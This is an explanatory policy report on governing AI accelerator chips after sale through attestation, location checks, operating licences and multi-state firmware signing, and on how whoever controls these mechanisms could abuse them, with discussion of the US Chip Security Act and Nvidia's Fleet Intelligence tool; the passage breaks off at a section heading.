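# Safeguards against the abuse of power in international control of AI chips

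## How an AI chip can be governed after it is sold

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a computer chip, or into its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), that report on how the owner uses the chip or restrict that use. The chips in question are the accelerators used in AI data centres, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. Governments already decide who may buy them. Several proposals would also give a state, or a group of states, some control over the chips after they are sold, by letting it check where they are, confirm what they have computed, change the rules they run under and, in some designs, shut them down. Proponents mainly want these functions for international agreements on dangerous AI, where rivals would want proof of each other's restraint. But whoever controls the functions could also use them to spy on, throttle or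 disable the chips of a rival state, a company or a citizen, so each proposal needs safeguards against abuse by its own operators. Most of those safeguards, and many of the mechanisms they would restrain, exist only as designs.

### Why states look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual argument for governing AI through computing power. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, which makes it hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Computing power is also simple to count. A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the lithography machines used to print chips, so a government needs to deal with only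 a few companies. The paper also lists the centralisation of power among the risks of this approach, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagreed about which of the mechanisms it describes would be desirable at all.

The export controls that the United States has applied to AI chips since October 2022 exploit these properties, but they act at the point of sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls assume it is possible to check where a chip goes afterwards and who uses it, but provide no way to do so. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would make those checks possible.

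### What is inside the chip

Nearly all of these methods depend on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number, attached to a message, that only one party could have produced but anyone can check. The signer holds two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. The signer shares the public key freely, and anyone can use it to check whether a signature matches a message. If someone alters the message, the check fails, and there is no practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

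An H100 can prove its identity to outsiders by signing with keys that Nvidia fuses into it at manufacture. When the chip starts up, secure boot blocks any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes rollback protection, a feature of some devices that compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory so that nobody can return the chip to an older release. The manufacturer can therefore control which firmware a chip runs long after selling it. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that requires occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, without any new hardware.

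In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware or configuration, and a program elsewhere checks it. Nvidia built this for cloud customers who do not want to trust the company hosting their data. It is part of a family of features called confidential computing, which run code in a sealed-off area (a trusted execution environment) that even the machine's owner cannot read. This protection was not designed to stop an owner with tools and unrestricted physical access. On devices without suitable defences, an attacker can get unauthorised firmware accepted by applying a brief voltage glitch during the signature check. In April 2026, Ansari still described GPU confidential computing as unable to cover workloads spread over several GPUs, while frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands.

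All of that is in commercial hardware today, but the next two components are only proposals. They come from a three-part 2025 study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA and based on a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a second, smaller processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. This guarantee processor would read the data and instructions going in and out, sign claims about them and block them if necessary. Its design would be open to inspection, which is easier to arrange for a small auxiliary part than for a whole commercial GPU.

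In the most robust version, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", the only path by which data can enter or leave the AI chip. It could then monitor how work flows between machines without access to the chip's internal workings. Petrie and Aarne give an order-of-magnitude estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast chip-to-chip links would require computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, or about 11% to encrypt everything that passes to and from its memory. Dedicated circuits might be more efficient. Ansari considers the full overhead of mediating a chip's traffic an open engineering question.

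Both processors would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure, since an owner who can reach the wiring can bypass the guarantee processor or steal its signing key. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two grades of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which is enough if the aim is to catch cheating. A tamper-responsive enclosure automatically erases secret keys or permanently destroys the chip when sensors detect a breach, for example by measuring the resistance of a fine conducting mesh in the wall. The overview keeps the trigger for erasure or destruction separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

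An enclosure that protects a chip from tampering must also let it shed up to 1,200 watts of heat, which makes the enclosure harder to design. Four security devices for sale in 2025 held the top rating under FIPS 140, the certification scheme for such enclosures, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still judge that state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

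The "flexible" in flexHEG refers to the update process. A flexHEG device could require a newly signed firmware update at a set interval (the update lifetime), for example every three months, and stop the AI chip from working if none arrives. Updates would repair security flaws and could also change the ruleset, the rules that the chip automatically enforces on the computations it runs. Depending on how the device is configured, the required signatures could range from the chip owner's alone to those of all or most members of a group of states (the approvers).

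### Three kinds of control

Petrie and colleagues sort the uses of such a device by what it lets an outsider do. In **verification**, the user of a chip proves a claim to somebody else, and the hardware doesn't restrict what the user does. For example, a developer may want to show that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs and attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on. Other guarantee processors add up the receipts and issue a single statement that the total stayed below the limit. The verifier never learns the exact total or anything else about the model.

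A simple running total can count the same operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the first chip's total would be 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each device keep a separate count for every source. For a million sources, the log would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips already exchange.

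A developer could also bring in the results of earlier work disguised as outside data. One remedy is to admit large amounts of data only after an auditor has vouched for their origin, and another is to delay the admission of outside data. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, someone who tried to reach 10^27 by restarting ten times would need at least 30 months.

A **ruleset** uses the same count to enforce a limit. The guarantee processor blocks any operation that would carry a training run past the limit, so nobody has to detect and punish a breach afterwards. Such rules generally bind all users alike, which makes it hard to single anyone out, but whoever writes them gains power over every covered chip with little effort. An owner can also voluntarily place its own chips under a ruleset for a fixed period, through a commitment that it cannot revoke and others can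 check.

**Discretionary enforcement** is power over a particular user or device. Petrie and colleagues' main example is the operating licence, a signed, time-limited permission that the chip needs to do some or all of its work. If a developer fails an audit, the authority can refuse to renew its licence, and the machines stop when the current one expires. The argument for this power is that hardware cannot detect intentions. A chip searching a program for security holes does the same arithmetic whether its owner means to repair the holes or exploit them, and only someone with information from outside the chip can tell the difference. But a licence that covers all use of the device amounts to a remote off-switch. The overview suggests softening this with a baseline ruleset, a fixed minimum of computation that the chip still permits without a licence.

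Petrie and colleagues argue that a verification-only system would give states no new coercive power. That seems right about the hardware, but they acknowledge that a government could compel users to supply the proofs.

### How a signal's delay reveals location

The form of verification closest to everyday use is a check on where a chip is. A landmark server, a machine at a known place, sends the chip a fresh challenge, the chip signs a reply with its identity key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than

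*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. (Signals in optical fibre move at roughly two thirds of that speed, so the real distance would usually be under 1,000 kilometres.) Each server gives a disc on the map, and the chip must lie where the discs overlap.

An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther from a landmark than it is, but cannot make it look closer. A smuggled chip therefore cannot be made to appear near a landmark in a permitted country, though a slow network may prevent a chip that is there from being verified. The measurement is usually precise only to the level of a country, and Petrie and colleagues note that a device could deliberately add delay to reveal no more than necessary. The device could also do the timing itself, without identifying itself to the landmark, and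 report only that it is in an allowed area.

A test with public measurement servers gives some idea of the accuracy. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compares the round-trip times to a rented GPU with its true site and with 11 decoy data-centre locations around the world. The timings were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the decoys, but not the other two. Of the 169 servers that responded, one reported an impossibly short round trip because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The method discarded that reading as an outlier, but the result still depends on the servers being where their operators claim.

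Location verification also depends on the right chip answering the challenges. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a GPU might extract its identity key, move the GPU elsewhere and leave a decoy behind to answer in its place. They propose identifying each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of by a stored key.

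If a chip needs a landmark's reply to run, the location check gives the landmark's operator discretion over enforcement. The operator can disable a particular device by not replying to it, unless the device can send its requests anonymously or use another state's landmarks.

### What exists and what does not

Location checks for AI chips are starting to move from research into commercial use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary prototype on H100 chips that uses signal delay to check location. It also says that Nvidia is developing its own version, which would measure how long chips' replies take to reach Nvidia-run servers. Separately, Nvidia said late in 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs,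 according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

The law lags behind the products. The US Chip Security Act, still a bill in mid-November 2026, would require a way to know where exported chips are, whether by site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) explains that the bill would not give anyone the power to disable a chip found in the wrong place. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to have operating licences and verify them before connecting.

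In the most systematic survey of readiness, Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement into four tiers. Some appear in more than one tier because a weak version is much easier to build than a strong one.

| Tier in Ansari's survey | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers' usage records, physical inspection, export controls |
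| Near-term | Needs engineering, no basic research | Location checks in software, attestation with commercial chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip counting of operations, flexHEG claims, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Concept without a clear route to construction | Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures |

The mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty between rivals are also the least mature. They include on-chip counting, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained and built-in enforcement. Inspection is an exception, since inspectors can visit data centres now and Ansari rates inspection a strong fit for treaties. Ansari's ratings are one author's reading of the public literature, so secret or proprietary work could be further along.

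Newer work has not changed much. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that confidential computing and related techniques already provide, or nearly provide, several of the functions associated with flexHEGs, but concedes that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware. The 2026 experiments described above concern identity and location rather than flexHEG itself. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements from outside the accelerator, but Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the full architecture or tested it against physical attack. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

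It is uncertain how long this would take. Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne and co-authors of 18 months to four years of development by leading chip firms, then another four years before enough chips carry the feature. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work: one to four years to change the designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 for older chips to drop out of frontier use. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, a manufacturer that began at the end of 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. The leverage that comes from concentrated chip-making erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

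Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for the large data-centre construction planned for the second half of the decade. By their own figures, hardware built into new chips cannot be ready by then. Retrofitted parts, such as a replacement for the network card that connects a server's GPUs to other servers, could be ready sooner, and new firmware sooner still. But retrofitted parts are easier to separate from the chip they guard, and firmware has only the limited physical protection already on the device. A treaty concluded in the next few years would probably have to rely on these stopgaps and use inspectors to make up for their weaknesses.

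## How control over chips could be misused

A signature on an update or an operating licence proves who approved it, but not that the approver acted fairly or that the signed code does only what its description claims. Someone who holds the keys can therefore abuse them without breaking any cryptography, and the chip will accept the result as genuine. FlexHEGs exist only as designs, so the first examples here are hypothetical, but the dispute over American control of exported chips, discussed afterwards, is real.

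### What a holder of the keys could do

Suppose one state holds the only update key that its rival's chips will accept, and the chips' firmware expires every three months. During a border dispute, the first state releases what it calls a routine security fix. The update also contains a list of the identity numbers of the chips in the rival's largest data centre. On a set date, the guarantee processors attached to those chips begin to corrupt a tiny share of the data passing through them, and training runs fail for reasons the engineers cannot find. The rival could have declined the update, but its chips would have stopped working when the old firmware expired.

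A hostile update like this would be hard to undo because rollback protection would keep owners from returning to the last version they trusted. Malicious code in the guarantee processor could also be used for spying, since in the interlock design even the weights of a trained model (the numbers that determine what it does) pass through that processor.

Refusing to renew a licence requires no code and leaves less evidence. Suppose a foreign cloud company runs 20,000 chips on 90-day operating licences and rents some of them to a government that the licensing state wants to isolate. When the company applies for renewal, officials say only that they are reviewing the request. The chips stop when the licence expires, or drop to a baseline ruleset if the design includes one, without anyone announcing a sanction. The authority can deny that it decided anything. It may not even have to let the licence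 lapse, because a company with a week left is likely to give in. Shorter licences let an authority stop a real violator sooner, but they also let it make this threat more often.

A rule that applies to every state can still harm some far more than others. For example, one state's developers might have to use older chips with little memory, so they split each model over many chips that exchange a great deal of data. A rival could propose a cap on traffic between chips and plausibly defend it as a way to limit very large training runs. The cap would barely affect the rival's newer chips, which each hold more of a model, but it would slow the older clusters by perhaps a third. A state could also use the cap to target a particular model, if its rival's leading developer uses a design that spreads the model's parts over many machines. A poorly designed safety rule proposed in good faith could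 do the same damage, so outsiders may not be able to prove bad faith.

Reporting requirements can become abusive gradually. An agreement might at first require proof only that no training run exceeded a limit. After an unexplained reading, monitors might ask for hourly figures on each chip's usage, and later for the names of cloud customers. A rival could tell from the hourly figures when a laboratory starts a large training run and when the run fails, and a government could learn from the names which newspaper or opposition party is renting computers. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of US chip tracking by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, acknowledges that a data centre's power use alone could reveal training schedules. Unlike wrongly stopping a chip, revealing this information to a rival cannot be reversed.

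### Who could do it

The actors who might misuse these functions differ in what they would first need to obtain and whom they would likely harm.

| Actor | What it would need | A plausible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One state | The signing key, or legal power over the firm that holds it | Threatens to let a rival's licences lapse during a dispute |
| A coalition of approvers | Enough members' signatures to pass an update | Writes rules that keep outsiders' chips slower than its own |
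| A government at home | Legal power over chip owners, cloud companies or the manufacturer | Demands an opposition group's usage records, or withholds a critic's licence |
| The manufacturer | Its firmware key, and customers who rely on its supplies | Slows older chips to sell new ones, or demands business data in return for support |
| An insider or key thief | A copy of the key, or access to the machine that signs | Locks chips for ransom, or sells licences to barred users |

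A state does not need to hold the keys to AI chips itself if its law applies to the company that holds them. The leading designers of AI chips are American, so US law applies to them. Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that tracking chips and remotely disabling them would bring "an enormous transfer of power to one actor", the United States.

Sharing the keys among several states makes it harder for any one of them to act alone, but it does not protect countries outside the group. The members could agree to hold outsiders back, and might sincerely regard this as non-proliferation. They could also fail to agree, and chips with expiring firmware would then stop working even though no one intended it.

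A government acting against its own citizens or companies needs less technology than other abusers would, because it can order users to supply proofs even where the hardware only verifies. Foreign approvers might refuse to sign an abusive ruleset, but they have no obvious way to stop a government from demanding records from its own users, and some would not want to.

The votes and treaties that restrain institutions may not restrain an insider, such as a technician who has copied a key. Unlike an authority, a thief could not refuse a renewal, but could use a stolen update key to lock the chips, which would accept the thief's update as legitimate.

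### What the Chip Security Act would allow

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, is the clearest case so far of one state seeking more power over chips after their sale. The bill is mainly about tracking chips. Disabling them is a separate power, and successive drafts have moved further away from it.

The first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in AI chips before export. It also ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have been a first step towards disabling them. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added a clause about kill switches, which shut a device down remotely. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered the bill as an addition to the annual defence bill. His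 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), no longer included the study of modifying chips.

The June text would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI chip exported for data-centre use. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but it need not be in the chip itself. Timed signals from a landmark server, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or attestations from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips would all qualify.

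The text provides that nothing in it may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing confines a device to a set area.) This wording supports a narrower reading than that of CAIS Action Fund, which describes it as an explicit ban. Congress would not be ordering Commerce to require kill switches, but it would not be forbidding the department to do so under other powers, which the same list of provisos leaves intact. Commerce would also have to assess stronger mechanisms within two years, including any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and could later make them compulsory. A plain prohibition would give foreign buyers a stronger guarantee.

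Commerce could record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and could require companies throughout the supply chain to provide this information. It could set different requirements for different regions and parties, for reasons that include foreign policy. The list of forbidden destinations starts with countries under a US arms embargo, but Commerce could add any other country. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. An administration could therefore monitor an unfriendly country's data centres much more closely than an ally's, even if it had no way to switch them off.

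CAIS Action Fund answers that companies would hold the location data and would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That describes the reporting duty in the 2025 bill better than the one in the later June text, under which Commerce may require a report if a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. A prolonged network fault might therefore trigger a report.

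Some supporters want the government to collect more. In the short critique *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues that the register should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman also objects that the bill's audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips before the auditors came. Both criticisms make sense for verification, but a register that is better at proving no chips are missing also reveals more about where a country's computing capacity is and who uses it.

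The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version of the Act approved in committee would add ten full-time employees' worth of work, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. With so few people, the Commerce Department would have to leave most of the checking to companies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the defence bill, along with two other measures to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that Beijing had denounced all three as attempts to weaponise trade and technology, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed them. On 3 December the last congressional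 leader whose agreement the sponsors needed accepted their inclusion in the final package, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They described the changes to the three bills as minimal. Congress had not published or passed the final text by then, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

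### From knowing where a chip is to stopping it

Representative Bill Foster, who plans the stricter licensing bill for 2027, has proposed that chips should not start up without a valid licence. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes him presenting technical controls as a way to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. A licence check would stop a smuggled chip from working, which tracking cannot do. But if the US government issued the licences, it could also refuse one to a lawful buyer whose government had fallen out with Washington, and Foster's intentions would not bind later administrations.

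Automatic shutdown would shift that discretion to whoever sets the areas where chips are authorised to run. Kellerman quotes a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggest that a chip could check its own location and deactivate itself, or limit its functions, in an unauthorised area. No official would have to decide whether to disable a particular chip, but anyone able to change the authorised areas could disable all of a country's chips in one step.

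A supplier can also acquire this sort of leverage without building a switch. Some European allies have worried that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it sold them. Kellerman cites reporting by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose sources told them that there is no kill switch as such. But the aircraft depend on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that pass through the United States, and a former US defence official told Farrell and Newman that Washington could block these. This is evidence that Washington has the capability and that allies fear it, but not that Washington has ever used it. AI chips with expiring firmware would create a similar dependence, except that both sides would know the exact date on which the firmware would expire.

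US policy on chipmaking equipment shows how a state can use servicing as leverage over machines it does not own. The Match Act, one of the two bills accompanying the Chip Security Act, would restrict what foreign suppliers can sell to China. An earlier version would have barred ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from servicing some existing machines. Under the current version, Eastland reports, ASML could service them with US permission. Refusing permission would take longer to cause harm than an expired licence, because a machine that can't be repaired keeps running until a part fails, but in both cases the owner depends on US approval.

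Neither method is needed where the user rents computing power, because the cloud company can enforce an export ban by closing the user's account. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the US Commerce Department has issued rules on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November 2026, to stop customers from getting around export bans by using data centres in third countries.

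### The dispute over backdoors

Foreign buyers do not always accept that tracking chips and disabling them are separate. In 2025 China's cyberspace regulator asked Nvidia whether location features could act as backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that give the United States access to secure Chinese networks. TRT World reports that Nvidia firmly denied this. The US tracking bill appears to have added to the regulator's concern, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

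Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches or backdoors and argued that both would be bad ideas for GPUs. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company's summary of its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." According to Transformer, Nvidia regards tracking and backdoors as essentially the same commercial problem, because it could lose market share if overseas customers distrust American chips for either reason.

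Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the security argument against kill switches does not depend on Nvidia. If a chip has a shutdown function for a government to use, anyone who steals the key or finds a flaw can use it too. Critics of the US bill often cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read the messages it protected. In 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a major flaw in its design, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

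CAIS Action Fund objects that the comparison with the Clipper chip is unfair because Clipper needed special hardware and exposed the content of communications, whereas location software could run on existing chips and would not have access to what they compute. This is a good defence of tracking, at least if the software collects nothing else, but it does not apply to a compulsory licence. An attacker does not need to read any data to benefit from attacking a licensing system, since the ability to interrupt thousands of chips is valuable in itself.

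Even if Nvidia's denial is true of the chips it sells today, China has another reason for doubt. Nvidia signs the firmware that its chips accept, and new firmware alone might be enough to make them require periodic authorisation. The US government could order Nvidia to sign an update that adds a shutdown function, although customers could decline the update if their current firmware did not expire. The suspicion has commercial effects even if it is wrong. After President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, TRT World reported that analysts doubted Chinese authorities would let companies buy it.

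### How an optional tool became a condition of supply

Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, began as a voluntary service. In December 2025 TRT World described its location feature as an optional update for data-centre operators. Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers reads measurements from the chips, without changing anything, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. TecnoAndroid reports that on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the components are authentic and correctly configured.

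Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that the software tracks GPUs but cannot shut them down or alter their behaviour, and that Nvidia published the source code so that customers could audit it. When Nvidia presented the tool, it said that its GPUs have no remote shutdown mechanism and no built-in physical tracker, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

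Jacobs thought that the voluntary version would do little against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline it. In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol. A new operator there that declines now forgoes partner status, which, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, brings preferred access to Nvidia's chips. At that stage the tool remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

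The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November is broader. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that it covers "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States, and is meant to let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau audit the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the exact method for verifying location in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

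In less than a year, a voluntary tool became a condition of doing business for some foreign customers. No legislature voted for this, and it required no change to the chips. Nvidia has distinguished software features "controlled by the user" from hardware backdoors, and CAIS Action Fund quotes the remark approvingly. The distinction is sound as long as the user can remove the software without consequences, but it is weaker when a cloud company's next delivery may depend on keeping it.

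The tool also collects more than an anti-smuggling audit should need. Besides location, Jacobs lists each GPU's utilisation, memory bandwidth use and brief power spikes, as well as the performance of the links between machines. Operators want these figures so that they can run their data centres efficiently, but the same figures would show a rival government in fair detail when and how a company trains its models. Nobody has shown that US officials have sought such data through Fleet Intelligence, and the stated purpose of the audits is only to check identity and location. However, only policy keeps the audits within that limit, because the tool already collects the other data.

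### Tracking without an off-switch

Supporters of tracking argue that it can stop smuggling without giving anyone control over lawful users. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. Kellerman cites estimates that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of China's AI training capacity, and possibly as much as 40%. Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that a shell company in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

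Location checks would show that the chips had left, or at least that nobody could confirm they were still there. Officials could then block further sales to the same buyers and look for the intermediaries. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to lead to more refused export licences and more people facing penalties. CAIS Action Fund emphasises that the chips would keep working wherever they were, because location software cannot stop them.

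Tracking would also be fairly cheap. IAPS researchers estimate that rolling out the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They also estimate that tracking would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer notes that a demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers, so the real cost could be lower.

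Chip security mechanisms may also benefit foreign buyers. CAIS Action Fund argues that if the United States cannot tell where its chips go, it has to either restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* similarly argues that confidence in a chip's destination would allow wider exports. Under the June 2026 text, Commerce would be asked to recommend any changes that would loosen export rules for chips with these mechanisms, but it would not have to make those changes.

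Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in July 2025 and asked for a full feasibility review first. Eastland reports that Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's decision to impose tracking on some of its own customers makes that objection hard to sustain. Another objection is that buyers who dislike surveillance could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer considers Huawei's chips far behind American ones in quality and scale, so this threat is weak for now, but it would grow as the gap closed.

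Supporters have a harder time dealing with chips that have already disappeared. Grunewald says that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000 GPUs. If the buyer was a shell company that no longer exists, officials may have nobody to punish, and the chips will keep running. Tracking mostly helps with the next shipment. Foster's licences appeal to supporters because they would make the smuggled chips useless. But every lawful buyer would then own chips that a foreign government could shut off, in order to stop smugglers whom better audits might have caught.

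Supporters are right that detecting diversion does not require an off-switch. But they have not yet shown that detection deters enough smuggling to satisfy Congress, and if it does not, pressure to add an off-switch will grow. Fleet Intelligence may provide the first large-scale evidence of whether detection is enough, since Nvidia can stop selling to a customer whose chips go missing but says it cannot shut the chips down.

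## Requiring several states to approve a rule change

An AI chip sold today needs only the manufacturer's signature to accept new firmware, so whoever controls the signing key can change the chip's rules alone. A flexHEG device could instead accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties have signed it, though no commercial AI chip works this way. Petrie and colleagues regard requiring approval by several major states as the most important design choice for preventing abuse of such a system.

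### How the device counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the check. The guarantee processor starts with the new firmware, a list of submitted signatures labelled with the signers' names, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number *k*. In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
digest  = SHA-256 hash of the firmware
counted = empty set

for each (signer, signature) submitted:
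    if signer is not authorised:        skip
    if signer is already in counted:    skip
    if signature matches digest and signer's public key:
        add signer to counted
        if counted has k members:       ACCEPT

REJECT
```

The first line computes the file's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit number that acts as a fingerprint for a file of any length. Changing one bit of the firmware gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make two files with the same hash. An approver can therefore sign the hash instead of the whole file, and the signature will not be valid for an altered version.

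Suppose the authorised signers are five states, A to E, and four must sign. Seven signatures arrive in this order:

| Signature submitted | Result | Signers counted |
|---|---|---|
| A, valid | Counted | 1 |
| A, a second time | Skipped as a duplicate | 1 |
| F, not an approver | Skipped as unauthorised | 1 |
| B, valid | Counted | 2 |
| C, made for an earlier draft | Does not match this hash | 2 |
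| D, valid | Counted | 3 |
| E, valid | Counted, and the device accepts the update | 4 |

The device counts each signer only once, so A could not approve an update alone by submitting its signature four times. It records a signer only after receiving a valid signature, so C could still submit a correct one after its mistake.

A state cannot vote against an update. It can only withhold its signature, which has no effect once four others have signed. It also cannot withdraw a signature it has already given. An old release with enough signatures would pass this check forever, so the device also needs rollback protection.

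The procedure does not check what the firmware does, so the approvers have to check this themselves. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chip owners could compile updates from published source code. An approver could do the same and check that the result's hash matches the one it is about to sign, if everyone's tools produce identical output from the same code.

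Petrie and Aarne also recommend signatures that a quantum computer could not break. Anyone who could work out private keys from public ones could forge all five states' signatures, so raising *k* would not help.

### How many refusals block an update

Suppose *b* of the *n* signers refuse. That leaves *n* − *b* who can sign, and the update fails if this is fewer than *k*:

*n* − *b* < *k*, which means *b* > *n* − *k*

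Since *b* is a whole number, the smallest group that can block an update has

*n* − *k* + 1

members. With five signers and a threshold of four, that is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. If only E refuses, the other four can still approve the update. If D and E both refuse, only three signers remain and the update fails.

The third part of the flexHEG study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), gives the number of votes needed to block a rule as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. In the example, that would be one vote, but a single refusal still leaves the four signatures that the update needs.

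The slip does not damage the argument, but it would matter in a negotiation, because a government that bargained for the printed number, *n* − *k*, would end up one vote short of a veto. States in this system may hold different numbers of votes, so *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number required to approve an update. Suppose A has four votes, B has three, and C, D and E have one each, and an update needs seven of the ten. A state needs 10 − 7 + 1 = 4 votes to block an update alone, so A has a veto. B has *n* − *k* = 3 votes and cannot block an update alone, because the other four states hold exactly seven.

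Weighted votes can also make small states look more influential than they are. In this example, A and B together can pass any update. The votes of C, D and E matter only if all three side with A against B.

Votes could be weighted by having the device add up the votes attached to each key, or by giving some states several keys. Aarne and Petrie mention that a state's votes could go to several representatives who are free to disagree, but they expect governments to make their representatives vote as a bloc. They also think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

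### Unanimity or a supermajority

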